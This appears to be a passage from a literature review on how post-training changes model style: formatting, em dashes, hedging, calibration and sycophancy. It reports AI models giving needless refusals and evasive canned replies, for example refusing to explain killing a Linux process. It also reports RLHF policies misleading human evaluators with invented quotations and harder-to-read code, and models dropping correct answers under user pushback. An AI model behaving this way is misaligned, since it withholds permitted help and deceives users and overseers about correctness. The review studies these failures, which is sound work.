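The first version cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 56%, but accuracy on chat dropped by 14 points. Bold text was so rare in the data that many training batches had none, which made the correlation meaningless. The researchers then sorted the pairs by whether they contained formatting and skipped the additional loss wherever no pairs had any. With this change, the reward model preferred bold in 50.5% of pairs and lists in 53%. Its chat accuracy was 97.2%, about one point below the original, and its reasoning accuracy rose to 89.7%.

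The researchers didn't train a policy with this correction, though it looks easy to apply. They used the corrected reward model only to rank eight existing models, several of which moved by two or more places. It is unknown whether training with it would have kept bold text near 0.37%. A policy could still learn to use formatting that the correction doesn't count, such as headers or emoji, or to use lists because they correlate with something else that scores well.

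### Formatting at later checkpoints

Few published studies plot a model's use of markdown by checkpoint, apart from some 2026 experiments that build a formatting bonus into the judge. Emoji have received even less attention. Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges prefer emoji but planted preferences only for bold text and lists, so their training runs don't show whether an emoji preference spreads in the same way.

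*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal responses to formatting during GRPO training on grade-school math. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable pattern in the text. Among features whose activity rose in step with the reward, most responded to paragraph breaks, new lines, markdown or boundaries between reasoning steps. One feature that responded to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward, and two that responded to new lines and section structure had correlations of 0.88.

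That run didn't use a judge. The reward depended on a required output format, and much of the early improvement came from learning that format. On a harder set of math problems, accuracy rose by 13 points under strict grading, which required the format, but by only 3 points under lenient grading. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during the same run will correlate. They don't show whether the reward favored markdown or how many answers contained it.

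### Bullet points and em dashes in finished models

Two studies from 2026 counted style features in the output of finished models and reached opposite conclusions about em dashes. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2.

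Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features in the output of 13 models and compared them with samples of the text used to train language models. On average, bullet points appeared 30.63 times as often in the models' output as in the samples. Em dashes appeared only 18.4% as often, which suggests that the models use them too rarely.

Freeburg's baseline consists of essays, the same genre as the models' output, but there are only eight of them and their em dash rates range from 0.33 to 17.1. For most models, Mahapatra used 100,000 documents from The Pile, which includes code repositories and technical forums as well as prose. An em dash appears in 0.038% of that baseline's tokens, or about 0.4 per 1,000.

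This difference can't explain the disagreement. The Pile's rate is far lower than that of the essays, so Freeburg's models would look even more excessive compared with the Pile. The studies must also differ in what they counted in the models' answers. Both tested GPT-4o mini, but Freeburg found 4.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Mahapatra's figure of 129% of baseline implies only about 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

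The prompts may explain some of the rest. Mahapatra asked for analyses of subjects such as remote work and climate change, which may invite bullet points and leave less connected prose for em dashes. Many of the models were also small open models, several from the Llama family, which pulls the average down. Even so, a gap this large for the same model suggests that the counting methods differed too. Mahapatra's absolute numbers also need some caution, because the bullet point figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, taken literally, would mean that about 15% of its tokens were list markers.

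Large ratios can also come from tiny baselines. In Mahapatra's most extreme result, a small OLMo model used headers at 209,675% of the baseline rate. Headers were so rare in the baseline that the higher rate was still only about one per 1,100 tokens.

Bullet points, headers and bold text almost disappeared from all twelve models' output when Freeburg asked for flowing prose without markdown, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. It used 3.9 in a further test that explicitly banned them. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.2 under the first instruction, which didn't mention em dashes. Freeburg suggests that models learn from markdown in their pretraining data to mark structure with dashes, and that later training amplifies or suppresses the habit.

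Freeburg acknowledges that this explanation fits almost any result. The one direct comparison was evidence against amplification. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the instruction-tuned version produced none. The instruction-tuned version also used markdown 5 times, compared with 28 for the base version.

Mahapatra compared four base models with their tuned versions. Deviation from the baseline increased in three of the four pairs, and in one it became thirteen times as large. The change in average deviation wasn't statistically significant, and Mahapatra concluded that alignment training doesn't cause the "AI voice". The test is weak evidence for that conclusion because it couldn't detect even a change that large.

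The difference between a base model and a finished one also combines the effects of every later stage of training. The finished model may have copied its formatting from SFT examples, learned it from a judge, or lost it when developers corrected a habit that users disliked. GPT-5.4, for instance, used only 1.4 em dashes per 1,000 words and no markdown in Freeburg's essays. We can't tell from these counts alone whether OpenAI changed the examples, the judge or something else.

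## Hedging and expressed confidence after preference training

Preference training can change how sure an answer sounds as well as how it looks. Researchers measure this in four ways, and the results can move in different directions in the same model. The first is hedge words, such as "perhaps" and "I think", which weaken a particular claim. The second is stock caveats, such as "As an AI language model" or advice to see a doctor, which recur in nearly the same form whatever the question. The third is stated confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. The fourth is the probability the model assigns to its own words, which users normally don't see. For example, a model could open every medical answer with a caveat and still put 99% of its probability on one diagnosis.

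### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 it states 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

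Calibration error can fall while confidence rises. A model that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. If training raises its confidence to 95% and its accuracy to 75%, the error drops to 0.20. Low calibration error also doesn't make confidence informative. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Many studies therefore add a second measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

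### Hedge words in the models of 2022 and 2023

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models multiple-choice questions, usually with a request to express certainty or uncertainty, and counted emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" and hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe". A base GPT-3 model and a version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while a version with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The sizes of these shifts are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI also didn't release the three models as checkpoints of one run, so differences other than the training method may have contributed. Across nine public models of the time, 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

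To look for a cause, the researchers used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a rater choosing the plain one 99.7% of the time.

The preference data used to train that reward model showed no preference that strong. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.72% and 2.95%, respectively. When raters compared plain text directly with text containing either kind of phrase, they chose the plain text about 9% more often. That is consistent with a score difference of at most about 0.4. As with length and bold text, the reward model seems to have amplified a slight tendency in the labels. But the test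 used questions with one well-known answer, where hedges are least useful, so it may overstate the penalty in longer answers.

Neither the raters nor the reward model favored emphatic statements over plain ones. Training with such a judge should remove both emphatic phrases and hedges, especially hedges. But the test asked models to express certainty, which probably discouraged plain answers, and emphatic answers scored higher than hedged ones. That could explain why RLHF models sounded emphatic even though nothing had rewarded emphasis itself.

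Leaving out hedges is enough to make a model sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up roughly 90% of hedged answers.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

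Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. They compared an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with a PPO version, and Tulu 2 7B with a DPO version. The ratings were spread across much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top after either PPO or DPO.

The researchers then tested whether reward models favor high confidence ratings. They made two copies of the same answer, added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and compared the scores. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher rating, even when raters had rejected the answer. Bad answers with high confidence ratings also outscored good answers with low ones much more often than they did when neither had a rating.

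This clear preference can't fully explain the policy's overconfidence. In the researchers' standard PPO runs, none of the 20,480 training prompts included an instruction to state a confidence score, so the reward model had few or no such scores to favor. Calibration was still worse than in the SFT model, while accuracy generally improved. The policy may have learned an assertive style from ordinary answers and carried it over to its confidence scores.

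Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters preferred and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

adjusted score = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. The signs reverse for an answer one point below average.

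Both corrections gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school math, retraining the reward model for Llama 3 8B cut the error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. However, the adjustment formula is linear in s, so expected reward is highest when the policy states either 0 or 10, depending on which side of the average the answer is likely to fall. The policy therefore has no incentive to report a 60% chance as 60%. The comparison with m also depends on the reward model's score for the answer, which may be wrong.

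### More approval without more right answers

A more confident style does the most harm if it stops people from noticing errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how often people approved a policy's answers with how often the answers were right, before and after PPO. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check them and could run their own tests.

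The passage questions used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate a hurried human checker.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
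| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either; on the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after PPO. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy got more answers right, and evaluators accepted its wrong answers far less often than they did after ordinary RLHF.

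These results show that answers became more convincing, but not that they contained fewer hedges. Counting only hedge words could have missed the other changes in the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the arguments from before and after training both include the words "I think Answer B is right", but the later argument adds invented quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy also contradicted itself less and wrote programs that were harder to read.

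### Early chat models that hedged more

Some of the first chat models hedged too much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes a model that hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed several possibilities. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the cause was their instruction to raters to reward epistemic humility. This may have led raters to favor hedged answers, and the reward model would then have learned that preference.

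*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless often gave evasive, canned replies to sensitive questions, such as "I can't answer that". Its harmlessness ratings fell late in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. The reward model dated from a period when they asked raters simply to choose the less harmful answer, which probably favored evasions. But the people who judged the checkpoints had newer instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one.

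That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't count evasive answers at each checkpoint. Ratings also fell late in training for a model trained only to be helpful, and they suspected this was because it had become too willing to assist with dangerous requests.

The paper's main method replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model that followed written principles. The resulting policy was almost never evasive, but with too much training it could turn harsh, or add reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers seemed to help. When the labeling model reasoned step by step, it gave one answer almost all the probability, and policies trained on such labels wrote more extreme answers. Keeping the probabilities in every label between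 40% and 60% gave better results.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing that caveats accumulate within a training run. The researchers trained a policy against a preference model based on the principle of doing what is best for humanity, and printed sample answers from successive steps. Later answers had more caveats and more referrals to professionals, and signs of over-training appeared after about step 250. The researchers attributed this to the lack of helpfulness data in the preference model. Without such data, nothing in the score offsets the reward for adding warnings. But a few sample answers can't show how common the caveats were, so the onset is only a rough estimate.

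The other comparisons of hedging and stated confidence described so far include only one measurement before preference training and one after. They can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden, and they would miss a rise that later reversed, as answer length did in one of AlpacaFarm's runs. When the two measurements come from separately released models, they also can't show that preference training alone caused the change.

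Lambert lists stock phrases, uninformative hedging, excessive apologies and needless refusals as common signs of over-optimization in early chat models. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process and treated the process as a living being. Lambert adds that system prompts and developers' decisions about what to refuse also shaped such answers, and that it is still unclear which training errors caused which symptoms. Such refusals have since become less common.

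### What decides the direction

Judges can push the same policy toward hedging or toward confidence, depending on how many errors they catch. Suppose a judge gives a confident answer 1 point if it looks right and −1 if it looks wrong, and gives any hedged answer 0.2. If the judge recognizes every error, hedging scores higher on average whenever the policy has less than a 60% chance of being right. If the judge misses half of the errors, a confident wrong answer scores 0 on average, and hedging scores higher only when that chance is below 20%. If the judge never notices errors, a confident answer always scores higher. Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers even before PPO, so they were closest to the judge that misses half of the errors.

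Instructions to raters can change how much reward a hedge earns. If raters reward humility for its own sake, as OpenAI suspected, a hedge may score well even on a question the policy can answer. The choice of prompts also matters, because a reward model can learn to score caution higher on requests for dangerous information and directness higher on trivia. A policy trained on both kinds of prompt could then become more evasive about chemistry and more certain about geography, and an average over all prompts would hide both changes.

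Hedges can also gain or lose favor because they occur alongside other traits that are rewarded or penalized. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was the more polite one. Those answers happened to contain 37% more hedges. On a separate test set, the correlation between the difference in hedges and the difference in scores rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also 29% longer, so the reward model may have learned to favor several traits at once, and the paper reports no policy trained against it. But the result fits the idea that preference data can make a judge favor hedging without anyone intending it. A length penalty could have the opposite effect, since hedges take up words. This may partly explain why Lamparth and colleagues' policy expressed more confidence as its answers got shorter.

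### Newer models after SFT, RL and DPO

Overconfidence persists in models released after 2024. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. On a broad multiple-choice test, the average calibration error of the answer probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the tuned ones in their usual chat format. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones. Those figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong.

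The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced overconfidence without retraining. However, the tuned models had gone through several training stages, so this comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of RL or DPO.

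In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) applied each method separately to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same data and 1,600 steps. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
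|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the calibration error, and only DPO lowered AUROC, so the paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that both methods made confidence less reliable. The researchers attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, and for GRPO the two changes were similar in size: accuracy rose 2.4 points and the error fell 2.8. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so any damage may have happened earlier. The experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair calibration. SFT's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, which included questions about whether an answer was correct.

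The effect of RL also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems with different methods. Before the RL version began to reason, its confidence ranked problems worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.53 for SFT and 0.59 for the starting model. After it finished reasoning, its confidence was more useful than that of any other version. Sampling many solutions and voting among only the most confident tenth raised the RL version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT version's from 59.8% to 54.4%. Three of the four benchmarks are small sets of competition problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

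In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) plot confidence by training step, using token probabilities rather than hedge words. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. On a competition set, average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities in an answer, but that product would be close to zero for a long solution, so the plotted measure was probably an average or covered only a short span.

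This run had no judge that could prefer a confident tone. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on confidence, so it penalizes a confident error no more than a hesitant one. Any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that such training drives the policy to put all its probability on a single solution. But the probability of the correct final answer does approach 1 on problems the policy learns to solve, and this concentration of probability can carry over to problems it gets wrong. Rising token confidence, like rising length, is therefore weak evidence of a biased judge, because both can happen without one.

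### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also make honest confidence the best strategy. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which uses the reward

R = z − (p − z)²

If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when the stated confidence p equals q, where it is q². Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward, and an answer that is more likely to be right still earns more. The confidence rule that Leng and colleagues added to PPO lacks this property.

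Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, written as 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. On factual questions, GRPO cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with strong overconfidence, defined as a stated confidence above 70%, fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% after.

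On competition math, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but produced lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO. They prove that accuracy and calibration conflict when a policy is overconfident and its confidence is higher on correct answers. An update toward correct answers then also raises confidence, which is already too high. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, so each reward updates only its own tokens. It also bases the confidence target partly on how many answers in the group were correct, which is less noisy than a single success or failure. Across five math benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead accounts for uncertainty when calculating each answer's advantage, and also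 reports high accuracy and good calibration.

RL cannot reinforce a level of confidence that the policy never expresses. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that a base model's sampled answers varied too little in confidence for ordinary RL to exploit. The same limit applies to rare formatting, but it is a bigger problem for confidence, because when a policy says "95%" every time, training has no other confidence levels to compare.

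Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert an explicit marker of uncertainty while it reasoned. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from the model finishing answers in the required form more often, which it did 59% of the time before training and almost always afterwards.

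## Style and agreement with the user across the released stages of open models

Most developers release only a finished model, but a few publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does this for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and Hugging Face does it for SmolLM3. The usual sequence is a base model, an SFT model, a model trained with DPO or a similar method, and a final model trained with RLVR. Outsiders can ask every checkpoint the same questions and see at which stage a behavior became more common.

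Four checkpoints per model allow only three comparisons between consecutive stages, and the data and the training method change together each time. If a feature grows between SFT and DPO, the cause could be the DPO loss, the answers in the preference pairs or how the developers labeled them. Base models also have no chat format, so researchers often have to prompt them differently. Some releases don't correspond to a training stage, such as SmolLM3's final model, which is a merge of the weights of two earlier checkpoints.

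Most studies of this kind concern sycophancy, and they disagree about which stage causes it.

### Three measures of sycophancy

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the stages of all three models on three benchmarks. The first, SycEval, uses math and medical questions. When a model's first answer is right, the researchers argue for a wrong one, sometimes with an invented citation, and count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. In the second, by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and views, then asks for the model's opinion. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, is mainly requests for personal advice. It measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

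| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
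| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The final models were more sycophantic than their base models on opinions and personal advice, but less so on SycEval. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four were in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of the sycophancy.

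The SycEval averages combine different trends on math and medical questions. From base to final, SmolLM3's rate fell from 65.6% to 25.2% on math but rose from 66.1% to 80.2% on medical questions. Tülu 3 followed the same pattern. The fall on math may only mean that these models became better at checking arithmetic. On medical questions, SFT raised the rate in all three families and preference training lowered it, although OLMo 3's rise and SmolLM3's fall were within the margin of error. OLMo 3's overall increase of 3.3 points during DPO came entirely from math.

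A missing checkpoint can also reverse the conclusion. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of training on reasoning data between the base model and SFT, and its SycEval rate after that stage was 24.5%. SFT then raised the rate to 53.4%, but a comparison of only the base and SFT checkpoints would show a decline, because the base model's rate was even higher.

Tülu 3's agreement with users on opinions rose 12.7 points during SFT and another 7.2 during DPO, mostly on philosophical questions. OLMo 3 gained 22 points after pretraining, of which only 8 came from SFT and 11.7, its largest increase, came during RLVR. Yang and colleagues emphasize that every SFT model had at least 85% of the final model's score, but that ratio is misleading here because the base models already scored about 72%.

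SFT had a much larger effect on personal advice. OLMo 3's base model validated the feelings of 26% of people who asked for advice, compared with 84% for the SFT model and 19% for human respondents. But only about a third of the base model's answers were coherent and relevant, and 47% of those were validating, so some of the increase came from the model learning to give coherent, relevant answers.

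The ELEPHANT averages in the table also leave out some of the largest changes during DPO. On posts where an online community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, indirect answers became 18 points more common in OLMo 3 and 16 points more common in Tülu 3. OLMo 3 also became 17 points less likely to accept the poster's framing.

Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three families, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. This comparison is of little use for judging DPO, which learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers activated the direction more strongly in all three families.

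The direction may also respond to something other than sycophancy. In both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of math problems about named people, such as a farmer weighing his cows. The researchers also acknowledge that other models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data, so imitation could pass on a habit that a judge had originally rewarded.

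### Evidence that preference training is the cause

The covariance theory by Shapira and colleagues predicts that sycophancy grows whenever a judge scores agreement higher. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that it grew during DPO in the same OLMo 3 model (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model answered correctly and challenged each answer in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

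Controlled retraining experiments gave much stronger evidence of cause than comparisons of released checkpoints. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the chosen and rejected answers produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the rate of the model trained on their answers.

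The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers seems to matter more than the chosen answers alone. Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that use both answers produced increases at least as large as DPO's.

This did not require a judge that preferred agreement. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy didn't reduce it. The model apparently picked up a trait of Qwen3-32B from many small differences between ordinary answers. The covariance theory describes a different route, in which agreeing answers score higher.

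In Tülu 3, the same training stage lowered or raised sycophancy depending on the answers used. The official DPO stage, which used pairs of answers judged by a GPT model, lowered it slightly. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy.

### A stronger pull or a weaker answer

Blank and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 look very different from the SycEval results, where DPO raised the rate by only 3.3 points. One reason may be that SycEval combines two kinds of test. The researchers object after the model has answered in half of the tests, and put the wrong answer in the prompt before the question in the rest.

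In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that these are separate behaviors with different origins, and that counting changed answers does not separate how hard a suggestion pushes the model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as the gap between the log-probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces this gap, so the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

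For example, a base model with a gap of 1 will switch its answer after a push of 2. If training raises the gap to 5 and the push to 4, the model will keep its answer even though the suggestion now pushes it twice as hard. Counting switches would make the trained model look less sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's answer over its second choice by about 2 to 20, which fits the high confidence that calibration studies have found after training. When the prompt suggested an answer, the trained models switched to it less often than their base models did, though the suggestion shifted them toward it at least as much. The base models already responded more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But mentioning an option without claiming it was right had between half and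 all of the effect of a professor's statement, so much of this apparent deference may come from the option's letter appearing in the prompt.

The base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Where a comparison was possible, every trained model gave in more often than its base model at the same level of firmness. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. SycEval and the tests by Blank and colleagues also show Tülu 3 becoming less sycophantic during DPO and OLMo 3 becoming more sycophantic. The same sequence of stages can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the data.

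This distinction doesn't resolve every disagreement. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, placed misleading cues in prompts, such as a user's guess or wrongly labeled examples. Four of five base models switched to the suggested answer less than 5% as many times as their instruction-tuned versions. The fifth, Qwen2.5, switched more often before tuning than after. Greater firmness after tuning can't explain the increase in the other four, because firmer models should switch less. Yao and colleagues tested several of the same models, so differences in the prompts may explain the conflicting results. The comparison also has only two checkpoints per model, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

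Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. They gave each model a short moral dilemma with a verdict already written as the model's own answer, then had the user disagree. They measured how often the model dropped the verdict after the disagreement, minus how often it did so after a neutral remark. The subtraction matters because OLMo 3 7B dropped the verdict after a neutral remark 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

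In most lineages, models already gave in to user disagreement before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. The effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps after instruction data was added late in pretraining. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Across lineages, the median size of the change between the base and final models was 11 points, counting increases and decreases alike.

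Preference training can leave a model's average rate of giving in to users about the same while greatly changing which questions it gives in on. Huang and Cai used the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B to predict which questions the final model would give in on. This removed 85% of the error that remained after they accounted for answers that change without pressure. Using a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%.

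### Habits of style after SFT

SFT can also create stylistic habits that no judge rewarded. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several of Tülu 3's odd habits to patterns in its SFT data. The model often ends solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanies 93% of such problems in the data. Models that the researchers trained on data without the phrase never produced it. Formal words such as "elucidate" can make Tülu 3 write unnecessary code, and 85% of the roughly 2,000 appearances of "elucidate" were in one coding dataset.

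They then followed three habits through SFT, DPO and RLVR: giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, omitting the introduction before Python code, and using a particular style of math solution when a question had an elaborate setup. For each habit, they compared responses to prompts with and without the trigger. The difference grew or shrank in later stages with no clear pattern, but the habits didn't disappear. A smaller difference could mean that a habit became rarer or that it spread to prompts without the trigger.

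The trend is more consistent in fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human-written stories. The table gives results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. The first measure is how unevenly the topic shifts from sentence to sentence, and the second is how much style varies between stories, with human writing set to 1.

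| Text | Unevenness of topic shifts | Variation in style |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.081 | 0.52 |

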